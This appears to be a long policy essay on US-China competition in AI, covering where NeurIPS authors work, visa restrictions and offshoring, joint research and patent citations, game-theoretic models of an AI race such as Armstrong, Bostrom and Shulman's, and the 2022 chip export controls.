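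The country of a researcher's first degree is a rough guide to nationality and probably understates the foreign share. Fei-Fei Li, whose ImageNet collection of labelled photographs helped start the current boom in AI, grew up in Sichuan but would count as American because her first degree is from Princeton.

MacroPolo (2020) found that 53 per cent of these authors worked outside the country of their first degree, but only about one in ten of those who had studied in the United States did. The number of NeurIPS authors with first degrees from China rose from about 100 in 2009 to nearly 1,000 in 2018, according to MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem*. In 2019, 56 per cent of the authors who had studied in China worked in the United States and 37 per cent worked in China.

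### Where they work now

Damien Ma and Binyi Yang did a similar count for 2025 in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026.

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | nearly half | nearly 60% |
| First degree in the US | 20% | – | 13% |
| Work in the US | 59% | 42% or 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 28% or 27% | 41% |
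| Share of the China-educated who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The 2019 figures are from Sheehan and Zhuang. The 2025 figures are from two reports on Ma and Yang's study, The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* and 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). For workplaces in 2022, the table gives MacroPolo's figure first and then Ma and Yang's. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, The Economist also counted the 2025 authors and got somewhat lower figures: about half had started out in China, and 37 per cent worked there.

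The table might suggest that Chinese researchers left the United States in large numbers, but a simple calculation points to something else. The share of all authors who had studied in China and worked in another country was:

2019: 0.29 × (1 − 0.37) = 18%

2025: 0.60 × (1 − 0.69) = 19%

This share hardly changed, although the two samples differ enough that a shift of a few points could go unnoticed. The big increase was in people who studied in China and stayed there. NeurIPS accepted more than three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so the number of its authors in the United States probably rose even though their share fell.

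Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had studied in China and worked in the United States. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. With only 100 people, the true rate of staying could be anywhere from about 79 to 92 per cent. This is similar to the rate for Chinese scientists with American doctorates, about 90 per cent of whom stay long term. The few who returned can still matter a great deal. One of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

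The United States has therefore kept most of the Chinese AI researchers it already had, but it attracts fewer new ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone. These figures imply that the number was about 55 per cent of its 2017 level a year earlier (0.11 ÷ 0.20 = 0.55), so about half of the total fall came in a single year, long after the measures of 2017 to 2020. Some of that year's fall may reflect a delay in the data, if people who have just moved take time to appear under their new address.

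Ma described the shift as both push and pull, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot now offer work at the forefront of the field, which few could in 2016. A 2026 analysis by the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, covers the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. More than half had never worked or studied outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States returned to China, and the length of their stay only weakly predicted whether they returned.

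China has been much less successful at attracting foreigners. If nearly 60 per cent of the 2025 authors studied in China and 69 per cent of those work there, then people who both studied and work in China make up about 41 per cent of all authors, which is China's entire share. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

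Conference papers are also becoming a worse guide to who leads in AI. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models that the AI Index counted for 2025, and developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95. Many of the people who build the most capable American models publish little, so a count of NeurIPS authors probably understates American strength. Some of them studied in China. According to 凤凰网, The Economist found that 15 per cent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university.

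### The travel ban and the H-1B suspension

Trump signed the first travel ban on 27 January 2017, a week after taking office. It barred citizens of seven mainly Muslim countries (Iran, Iraq, Libya, Somalia, Sudan, Syria and Yemen) from entering the United States for 90 days. Courts blocked it within days, and the administration rewrote it twice. The Supreme Court upheld the third version in June 2018, and Biden repealed it in January 2021.

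The US travel ban never covered China. Among the countries it did cover, Iran was the important one for AI, with about 12,600 students in the United States in 2016–17, many of them in graduate engineering programmes. The third version of the ban let Iranian students in after extra screening but barred most other Iranians, including those coming for a job. Many Iranian students also had single-entry visas, so if they went abroad for a conference, they needed a new visa to return and could not be sure of getting it.

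The H-1B visa affects far more AI researchers. It lets an American employer hire a foreigner for a job that requires a degree, and it is the usual route from an American doctorate to an American company. The government issues up to 85,000 new H-1B visas a year to companies, and universities are exempt from the limit. In 2017 Trump ordered officials to apply the rules more strictly, under the slogan "Buy American and Hire American". The rejection rate more than tripled, according to The American Bazaar.

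On 22 June 2020 Trump suspended the entry of new H-1B workers until the end of the year, and later extended the suspension to March 2021. His stated reason was to protect American jobs during the pandemic. The order applied to people outside the United States without a valid visa, so a Chinese graduate already in California could still switch from a student visa to an H-1B. In October a federal judge exempted the members of several large business associations. Most American consulates had already stopped routine visa work in March, so the order's own effect on hiring is hard to measure.

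Investors still took the order seriously. Dany Bahar, Prithwiraj Choudhury and Britta Glennon estimated in 2020 that its announcement cut the market value of large American companies by about 0.45 per cent, or $100 billion. Trump returned to both policies in his second term. In June 2025 he barred citizens of 12 countries from entering the United States, this time including Iranian students, and in September he imposed a $100,000 fee on most new H-1B applications for workers abroad.

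### Hiring abroad instead

A company that cannot bring an engineer to Seattle may employ the same engineer in Vancouver, Bangalore or Beijing. Glennon's *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* studies how often this happens by linking visa records to data on American multinationals and their foreign subsidiaries.

In 2004 the annual limit on new H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000, which hurt companies that relied on these visas much more than companies that didn't. *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (NBER, 2020) found that the dependent companies then increased employment at their foreign subsidiaries by 27 per cent more than the others. This is a difference-in-differences estimate, so it could be wrong if the dependent companies had been about to expand abroad anyway.

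The second comparison avoids that problem. When there are too many applications, the government allocates visas by lottery, so two companies that want the same number can get very different numbers by luck. According to the Cato Institute's summary (2020), both methods showed that companies short of visas hired more people at existing foreign subsidiaries and opened new ones, mainly in China, India and Canada. The effect was strongest in companies that do a lot of research. Patenting at the foreign subsidiaries also rose.

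For every visa rejection, the average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad, or about 400 for every 1,000 rejections. Americans did not necessarily get the other 600 jobs, because companies may have left some unfilled, hired foreigners who already had visas, or given the work to contractors.

A government that wants to keep technology at home should care where jobs move as much as how many move. A job that moves to Canada stays with an ally, but one that moves to China trains people whom Chinese companies can later hire. Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft opened in Beijing in 1998, is an example. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. But the laboratory also contributed a lot to American AI. In 2015, Kaiming He and his colleagues there published ResNet, a way to train much deeper neural networks. Developers now use the idea in nearly all generative AI,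 and the paper is the most cited of this century by *Nature*'s count. Kaiming He is now a professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind.

Glennon's data come from a time when American companies were keen to expand in China. These companies are more cautious now, and in 2024 Microsoft offered several hundred of its AI and cloud staff in China a transfer to other countries. An applicant refused an American visa today is probably more likely to go to Canada or India, or to join a Chinese company, than to work in an American laboratory in Beijing. Visa limits may therefore strengthen Chinese companies more directly than they did in her data, because some of these applicants would work for competitors of American companies.

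### Joint papers

American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and China overtook Britain as the United States' largest research partner in 2017, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). Their joint AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, according to the 2023 AI Index, but grew by only 2.1 per cent from 2020 to 2021, the slowest growth since 2010.

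The timing fits the investigations of scientists that began in 2018, but it also fits two other explanations. The pandemic stopped the visits and conferences where researchers find partners, and Chinese researchers needed American partners less. Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, measured the delay before Chinese AI research took up the topics Americans were working on, and found that it had disappeared by 2018. The Stanford HAI report for 2026 ranks China first in AI publications and citations. China produced 41 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

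Collaboration slowed but did not collapse. Microsoft alone has taken part in at least 92 joint papers with Chinese organisations since 2018, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024. They found that collaboration networks grew more complex in all five subfields they compared. In machine learning, the subfield closest to today's large models, international collaboration was concentrated in fewer partnerships than in the others, which would make it more vulnerable if the largest partnership broke down. However, they grouped the papers into five-year periods, which are too long to show a change in 2018 or 2019.

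In 2023 Bedoor AlShebli, Shahan Ali Memon, James Evans and Talal Rahwan used data on more than 350,000 AI scientists and five million papers to study whether the US and China do better work together. They matched joint papers with similar papers with authors from only one of the two countries, and found that the joint papers had more impact throughout the period studied. They also found that joint papers were still fairly rare, and that scientists who moved between the two countries often kept working with people in the country they had left. Min and colleagues likewise report that joint papers are cited more than either country's own.

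Matching rules out some explanations, such as that joint papers come from more productive years or fields. It can't rule out that scientists save their best ideas for partners abroad, because no database records how good an idea was at the start. A wider audience could also raise citations without any improvement in the work. In an invented example, a typical American paper gets 10 citations from Americans and 2 from Chinese researchers, and a Chinese paper gets the reverse. A joint paper of the same quality that appeals equally to both audiences would get 10 from each, for a total of 20 instead of 12.

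Partnerships that broke up for outside reasons provide better evidence. Aghion and his co-authors found that paper quality fell among Americans' former partners in China. Selection can't easily explain that fall, because these researchers had chosen their partners before the China Initiative existed. The study covered many fields, though, and AI researchers may need foreign partners less than most researchers do, because they share so much code and so many papers online. Collaboration therefore probably accounts for some of the extra impact of joint AI papers, but the matched comparison is likely to overstate its effect.

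### How much China depends on American ideas

Two studies seem to contradict each other on whether Chinese inventors still need American research. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) found that Chinese patents now draw more on Chinese science than on American science. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese AI patents still rely heavily on American technology.

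Chen and Esposito translated 6.7 million Chinese patents into English and searched earlier scientific papers for the technical phrases in them. They divided credit for each phrase among countries according to who had published the papers containing it. China's share of the credit rose from 1 per cent in 2000 to 26 per cent by 2025, and the American share fell from 32 per cent to 17 per cent. China was also ahead in AI and semiconductors, while the United States kept a small lead in biotechnology, quantum technology and high-performance computing.

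This measure depends heavily on how much each country publishes. Suppose a phrase appears in 100 papers, 30 of them Chinese and 15 American. A patent that uses the phrase counts as 30 per cent Chinese and 15 per cent American. If Chinese laboratories publish another 50 papers with the same phrase, the next patent to use it counts as 53 per cent Chinese (80 ÷ 150) and 10 per cent American, even though the inventor used the same idea.

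Chen and Esposito therefore also checked where each phrase first appeared. The figures are for Chinese patents from 2025.

| Age of the phrase | First appeared in the US | First appeared in China |
|---|---|---|
| More than ten years | 41% | 3% |
| Up to ten years | 12% | 46% |

In 2000, 21 per cent of the newer phrases had come from the United States and 7 per cent from China. The reversal is the strongest part of their case, because it does not depend on who publishes most about an existing idea. But newer phrases are only a small minority of the phrases in Chinese patents, and a new phrase does not always represent an important idea. An old phrase can also acquire a new meaning. Economists wrote about "diffusion models" decades before AI researchers used the term for software that generates images.

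A more serious problem for AI is that Chen and Esposito included only papers from established journals, while AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper in which Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared at NeurIPS. It has by far the most citations of any paper on the list that Li, Jin and their co-authors compiled. Leaving out conferences could easily make American AI research look less important to Chinese inventors than it is.

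Fang and colleagues trained a language model to recognise AI patents, then looked at which earlier patents these cited. About 97 per cent of the patents the model picked out were AI patents. China now receives more AI patents a year than the United States, and AI makes up a similar share of all patents in both countries. Citations between the two have increased over time, which is the opposite of decoupling. But Chinese AI patents rely heavily on American ones, while American patents cite Chinese ones much less.

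A patent citation identifies an earlier invention that an applicant or examiner considered relevant, so it is better evidence than a shared phrase that one inventor built on another's work. But patent citations have their own biases. American companies patented many basic AI methods early, and later inventors have to cite them even if the current leaders are in other countries. American applicants and examiners may also overlook relevant patents written in Chinese, which would make the United States look less dependent on China than it is.

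The same invention can support both findings. Suppose an engineer in Shenzhen patents a way to run a language model with less memory. The patent mentions an "attention mechanism", a phrase that appears in thousands of Chinese papers, so Chen and Esposito's method would credit much of the science behind it to China. The patent also cites an earlier Google patent, so Fang and his co-authors would count it as relying on American technology.

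Chen and Esposito conclude that Washington no longer has the leverage to slow Chinese innovation by restricting access to science. Fang and his co-authors think tighter restrictions would hurt China more than the United States, though they warn that these could slow innovation more broadly. But their evidence doesn't show that Washington could cut China off from the ideas themselves. Patents are public, so an engineer in Shenzhen can read Google's patents whatever American officials decide.

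Restrictions on people and joint projects can withhold only unpublished knowledge, such as the many small decisions that make a large training run succeed. Neither study measures this knowledge, which moves mainly when people change jobs or work side by side. Refusing an engineer a visa can stop it from reaching the United States as easily as it can stop it from reaching China.

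## 2016 to 2020: models and arguments about a national AI race

In 2018 the number of AI papers co-written by American and Chinese researchers was still rising each year, but politicians and investors had begun to describe AI as a race between the two countries. A race gives developers a reason to skip tests and precautions that take time. In January 2017 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, warned of a "harmful race to the finish where corner-cutting starts happening and safety gets cut", a remark the political scientist Allan Dafoe later quoted in a talk. Hassabis expected the problem to be especially hard once national governments were involved.

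### How AI became a national race

On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer 2017) points out that he also called a monopoly undesirable and promised that Russia would share its know-how, as it did its nuclear technology. Some news outlets nonetheless took the remark as a plan for conquest. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, credits the speech with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics.

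A year later Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, published *AI Superpowers*. Lee argued that researchers had already made the main breakthroughs and that success now depended on applying them. He thought this would favour China, which had more data, fiercely competitive entrepreneurs and a helpful government. In the New Statesman's summary (2019), Lee saw the two countries as "locked in an AI arms race", though his book also warned against arms-race rhetoric. Lee invested in Chinese AI companies, so he stood to gain from optimism about China. The large language models that American laboratories developed over the next few years suggest that he dismissed new research too early.

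The British investor Ian Hogarth named the trend in his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*. He expected AI to destroy millions of jobs, change warfare and speed up science, and thought governments would find it too important to leave to the market. He listed nine things a government could do, starting with the most common, such as paying for research and setting standards. Blocking foreign takeovers, investments and partnerships came further down the list, and nationalising AI companies came last. He predicted that governments would make much more use of the measures near the bottom. The United States was already blocking takeovers, and within a year it had also cut off some partnerships.

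Hogarth also thought that if governments came to see AI as they had once seen nuclear weapons, investment could grow 10 to 100 times and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would arrive sooner. He did not welcome this, and wanted AI to become a global public good like GPS. But he expected a period of nationalism first, and thought smaller countries should protect their AI companies to have a say in what followed. He asked whether Britain should buy DeepMind back from Google.

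The American government adopted the language of a race soon afterwards. The August 2018 defence bill, which contained the new laws on export controls and foreign investment, also set up a National Security Commission on AI. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and other members worked for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In its 2021 final report, which the AI Now Institute quotes, the commission wrote that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". It wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead in chips and to spend far more on AI research, which would also have benefited some members' employers. But it also proposed an agreement in which the United States, Russia and China would each promise to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans.

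### How far behind China was

Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, read the Chinese plans in Chinese and thought that talk of a race was misleading. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), Ding estimated each country's share of the world's AI capabilities by averaging its shares of four things needed to develop AI.

| Driver | Measured by | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip production, funding for makers of programmable chips | 5.8% | 46.2% |
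| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research | AI experts, presentations at a leading conference | 16.8% | 37.3% |
| Companies | Number of AI companies, investment in them | 25.9% | 41.1% |
| Average | | 17% | 33% |

By this measure China had about half the capability of the United States. Ding called the index a first attempt, and phone users are a crude measure of data, but the index can be used to test Lee's argument that data would decide the contest. Ding calculated that data would have to matter more than four times as much as each of the other drivers for China to match the United States, though his figures give about five times.

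The index also shows how much a comparison of the two countries depends on the choice of statistic. Hogarth was struck that Chinese start-ups received 48 per cent of the world's AI start-up funding in 2017. Ding included that figure, but also reported that Chinese AI companies received 6.6 per cent of investment from 2012 to 2016, while American ones received 43.4 per cent. Both figures are accurate, but the 2017 figure may reflect one unusually good year.

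Ding also disputed that China was a single competitor with one goal. Ministries, cities and companies pursued their own interests. Tianjin, for example, announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan of July 2017. Ding thought the main motive was economic growth, but he also found signs of rivalry. Chinese planners used American strategy as their reference point, and two professors who had advised on the plan described the 2016 victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo program over a Go champion as a "Sputnik moment".

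Chinese experts disagreed about safety much as Western ones did. Researchers at the technology company Tencent helped write a book that called for "strong regulations", while the dean of Tsinghua University's law school thought people should embrace AI and worry less. But they had little contact with Western safety researchers. Only one of the more than 150 people at a well-known 2017 conference on beneficial AI in Asilomar, California, worked for a Chinese institution. In testimony to a congressional commission in 2019, Ding again concluded that China was not about to overtake the United States in AI technology.

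### The race model

The best-known model of an AI race is older than most of this debate. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which covers its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so:

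score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's safety matters, and a disaster is equally bad for everyone.

| Outcome | Value to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI works | 1 |
| A rival wins and the rival's AI works | 1 − e |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

Enmity, written e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors left out values above 1, which would describe a team that prefers a disaster to a rival's success.

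Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters more than risk-taking. Complete safety sets a team back by a tenth of the maximum capability if µ is 10, but by twice the maximum if µ is 0.5.

The model then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

### Two teams with a known gap

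Suppose µ is 2, team A has a hypothetical capability of 1.5 and team B has one of 1.2, and both teams know these values. If both choose complete safety, A wins 0.5 to 0.2. But B could win by lowering its safety to just under 0.7, so A lowers its own safety to stay ahead, and B then has to lower its safety further.

A can stop once B gains nothing by overtaking. To overtake, B's safety has to be lower than A's by at least the gap in capability, Δ, which here is 0.3. Winning is then worth s − Δ to B, where s is A's safety. Letting A win is worth (1 − e) × s. The two are equal when:

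s − Δ = (1 − e) × s, so s = Δ ÷ e

| Enmity | A's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or less | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.3 ÷ 1 = 0.3 | 70% |

At an enmity of 1, B could overtake A only by dropping every precaution, which would make disaster certain. At 0.5, B could win with a safety level of 0.3, but A's victory is already worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to B, so B has no reason to try. The better team wins in every row, but its victory becomes more dangerous as enmity increases.

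Racing leaves both teams in this model worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for a team's average payoff before anyone knows which team is more capable. With two teams, µ at 2 and enmity at 1, the payoff is about 0.29, but it would be 0.5 if both teams could commit to complete safety.

### Why knowing a rival's progress can be dangerous

Now suppose that neither team knows its own capabilities or the other's. Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI researchers at the time were close to this position, since they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

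A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e) × s, or e × s. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε ÷ n for n teams. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives:

s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With µ at 2 and two teams, both choose complete safety at any enmity up to 1. If each team knows only its own capability c, the formula becomes:

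s = c ÷ (1 + e × (n − 1)), up to a maximum of 1

At an enmity of 1, team A would choose 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. The risk of disaster from the same two teams is therefore 0 per cent if neither knows any team's capability, 25 per cent if each knows only its own and 70 per cent if each knows both.

Information is dangerous in a close race because it lets a team work out exactly how much safety it has to give up to win. A team that knows nothing and cuts its safety by 0.1 gains only 5 percentage points in its chance of winning (0.1 ÷ 2). But if two teams know they are level, either can win for certain with the smallest cut.

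In a lopsided race, information has the opposite effect. If B's capability were 0.5, the gap would be 1.0, and A could choose complete safety if it knew this. If A knew only its own capability, it would still choose 0.75. The claim that information raises the danger is about the average over all possible pairs of teams. The formulas give these average risks for two teams:

| What the teams know | µ = 2, e = 0.5 | µ = 2, e = 1 | µ = 1, e = 0.5 | µ = 1, e = 1 |
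|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Own capability | 19% | 33% | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 42% | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know nothing are always safest. But in the third column, where skill matters less and enmity is moderate, teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only about themselves. Nobody has measured µ or e for real AI developers, so the percentages are useful only for comparing situations.

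More competitors usually raise the risk. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 0 to 60 per cent if the teams know nothing, and from 42 to 67 per cent if they know everything. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore favoured mergers and joint projects, which reduce the number of teams and the enmity between them.

### The policies of 2016 to 2020 in the model

In this model, nationalism corresponds to higher enmity, closed research to less information, and an export control to a wider gap in capability. In the table, team A is American and starts with a capability of 1.5, and team B is Chinese and starts with 1.2.

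| Change | Gap | Enmity | What the teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.5 | Everything | 40% |
| Nationalism grows | 0.3 | 1 | Everything | 70% |
| Export control slows B | 0.6 | 0.5 | Everything | 0% |
| Export control slows B and nationalism grows | 0.6 | 1 | Everything | 40% |
| Export control spurs B to catch up | 0.1 | 0.5 | Everything | 80% |
| Research closes | 0.3 | 0.5 | Own capability | 0% |
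| Research closes and nationalism grows | 0.3 | 1 | Own capability | 25% |

The fourth row is the most relevant to American policy. When both teams know everything, safety depends on the ratio of the gap to enmity. An export control that doubles both leaves safety unchanged, and one that doubles enmity but widens the gap by less makes a disaster more likely. The fifth row depends on whether controls slow Chinese technology or spur it, which is disputed. If they spur it, they both narrow the gap and increase enmity.

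The benefit of closed research is doubtful in practice. The investigations and visa limits of 2018 to 2020 discouraged joint work, and this hid methods more than capabilities. A company that sells its models shows rivals roughly how good they are. Armstrong and his co-authors also warned that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. In their model, with µ at 2, the average risk rises from 23 to 33 per cent if closing research raises enmity from 0.5 to 1. The model also leaves out safety methods that one team could learn from another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

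Ignorance is harmless in the model partly because the teams know the range of possible capabilities and calculate calmly. Real governments that don't know a rival's progress may assume the worst. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) gives the example of the atomic bomb, which the United States built partly because it feared that Nazi Germany was building one. The German project was far behind. More information might have reduced the pressure on the Americans, as it does in the model for a team with a large lead.

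### What the model assumes

The model assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, whereas *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that only the careless developer suffers. In the 2019 model, AI development takes many rounds, and in each one a developer either pays for precautions or skips them and moves faster.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) works through a similar game with numbers. Two developers who are always careful get 59 each. If one is careless, it gets 121.6 unless disaster strikes, and the careful one gets 5.4. If both are careless, each gets 68 unless disaster strikes. When p is the chance that a careless developer loses everything:

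two careful developers stay careful if 59 ≥ (1 − p) × 121.6, so p must be at least 51.5%

two careless developers stay careless if (1 − p) × 68 ≥ 5.4, so p can be as high as 92.1%

Between 51.5 and 92.1 per cent, the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. Below 51.5 per cent, both are careless, even though only they bear the danger. Being careful offers even less protection in the Armstrong model, because a rival's disaster also ruins the careful team.

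A third kind of race model assumes that countries want only to be stronger than their rivals. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's, multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". If safety work slows progress, each country does as little of it as possible. But this measure of security leaves out the risk of a disaster, so the assumptions nearly guarantee the result. In the Armstrong model, the teams fear disaster, so they sometimes choose complete safety.

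Most of these models also assume that safety work only slows a developer down, but some of it improves products. Training language models on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and made them much more useful to customers. The more safety work improves products, the weaker the pressure to cut it.

### The dangers of race talk

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one. They warned that both the race and the description could encourage developers to neglect safety or make conflict between countries more likely. They noted that countries such as China had announced ambitious goals, so they did not think the race was imaginary, but they wanted researchers to look for descriptions of AI that encouraged cooperation.

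In the Armstrong model, talk alone could do harm by making a leader underestimate its lead. Suppose A's real lead is 0.6 and enmity is 0.5, so complete safety would be the right choice. If alarming speeches persuade A that its lead is only 0.2, it will choose a safety level of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, and the risk of disaster will rise from 0 to 60 per cent. Ding's estimate that China had half of America's capability therefore mattered for safety as well as accuracy. Something similar happened around 1960, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States was ahead, but it went on to build about a thousand long-range missiles of a new type.

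This argument assumes that leaders act on the rhetoric they hear. Some may use it only to win votes or budgets, and changing the words would not remove their reasons to compete. Talk of a race may also be accurate, and a rival that really is close behind could still overtake if leaders played the race down. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice is most useful where people exaggerate how close the race is or how much the winner would gain. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to this in slides for the Future of Life Institute (2019), where he wrote "Beliefs matter" and asked what would happen if AGI seemed imminent and the winner's lead looked unassailable.

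### Conditions for cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, asked when competing companies would choose to be careful. They identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely: trust that the other company will cooperate, large gains if both do, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that cheats, and a bad result for both if neither cooperates.

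Their reasoning is easiest to follow with invented payoffs for one company.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 0 |
| Company is careless | 8 | 3 |

If p is the company's estimate of the chance that its rival will be careful, being careful pays when:

10p + 0 × (1 − p) > 8p + 3 × (1 − p), so p > 0.6

The company needs to be more than 60 per cent sure that its rival will be careful before it should be careful itself. A fine that cut the reward for cheating from 8 to 6 would lower this threshold to 43 per cent. Nationalism raises it. If losing to a foreign rival feels worse, so that being careful alone is worth −3, the threshold is 75 per cent. If cheating on a careful rival were worth 12, more than cooperation, the company would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which carelessness is the better choice whatever the rival does.

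Askell and her co-authors did not think this outcome inevitable. Drug companies also gain from being first, but regulation, liability and customers' demands stop them from selling untested medicines. AI companies deal with each other repeatedly, so they can later punish one that cheats. Being first may also be worth less than companies think, since latecomers in many industries have learned from the pioneers' mistakes and overtaken them. Askell and her co-authors suggested joint safety research, correcting false beliefs about rivals, more openness to outside scrutiny and rewards for high standards. They mentioned OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if it came close to building AGI first.

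Their proposals are less convincing for rivalry between states. An American court can fine an American company, but no court or regulator can make both the American and Chinese governments obey. Governments also struggle to verify what foreign laboratories are doing. Askell and her co-authors acknowledge that their analysis assumes each side understands the other's actions, and they leave open how far it applies to government-led development. But trust and joint research matter between countries too, and the measures of 2018 to 2020 reduced both.

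*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) supports part of their argument with a game in which two companies keep adjusting their speed. Both are more likely to hold back if safety research advances quickly, if outrunning it is very dangerous and if they care about the distant future. But in one version of the game, both may still race even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

### The case for a clear lead

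Another reply is that there is a race, and that the safest outcome is for one side to be far ahead. Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a project with a large lead could be more cautious. Askell and colleagues cite a similar result from research on continuous technology races: the further ahead a leader is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. In the Armstrong model, too, A can choose complete safety once its lead is at least as large as its enmity. This is the best safety argument for export controls, but it depends on several assumptions.

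A larger lead can make the leader more cautious only if the leader knows how far ahead it is. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses the same level of safety whether its rival is close or far behind. A government that slows its rival while both sides hide their work may therefore produce little extra caution.

The leader also has to use its lead for safety. The teams in the model do so because they know exactly how likely a disaster is and treat it as a total loss. A company that thinks the risk is small would probably use the extra time to get further ahead or earn more money.

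Export controls raise A's safety only if they slow A's closest competitor. If a second American company has a capability of 1.4 and enmity is 1, A's safety is only 0.1, even after controls cut the Chinese team's capability from 1.2 to 0.6. Enmity between two American companies may be lower than between countries, but their commercial rivalry could be just as intense, and export controls do not reduce it.

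Finally, the country that has fallen behind has to do no harm. In the Armstrong model, a losing team never releases anything, so its carelessness does no harm. A real country that is behind may take more risks to catch up. The 2026 race experiment found that falling behind drives unsafe development. A government that expects to lose permanently might also sabotage the leading country or threaten war.

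Trying to gain a lead can start a race. Supporters of racing often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States should race whatever China does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing makes the other side more likely to race. If China would otherwise have moved slowly, American racing creates the close competitor it was meant to prevent, whereas American restraint gives up part of the lead without preventing a race if China would have raced anyway. Ding's evidence in 2018 suggested that China was well behind, watched American policy closely and cared most about economic growth, so Washington probably had some influence over whether China raced.

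## 2021 to 2026: controls on AI chips and the pace of AI development

In September 2022, Jake Sullivan announced that official US policy was now to seek "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. Previously, he said, the United States had tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead. Three weeks later, on 7 October, BIS restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to the whole of China.

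The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) reused the foreign direct product rule, which BIS had extended against Huawei in 2020. What mattered now was the chip and the country, not the customer:

licence needed = (factory uses listed American technology) AND (chip reaches the performance limits) AND (chip is going to China)

BIS reviewed most license applications under a presumption of denial. Its stated reasons were nuclear weapons design, military planning, surveillance, and China's goal, declared in 2017, of leading the world in AI by 2030.

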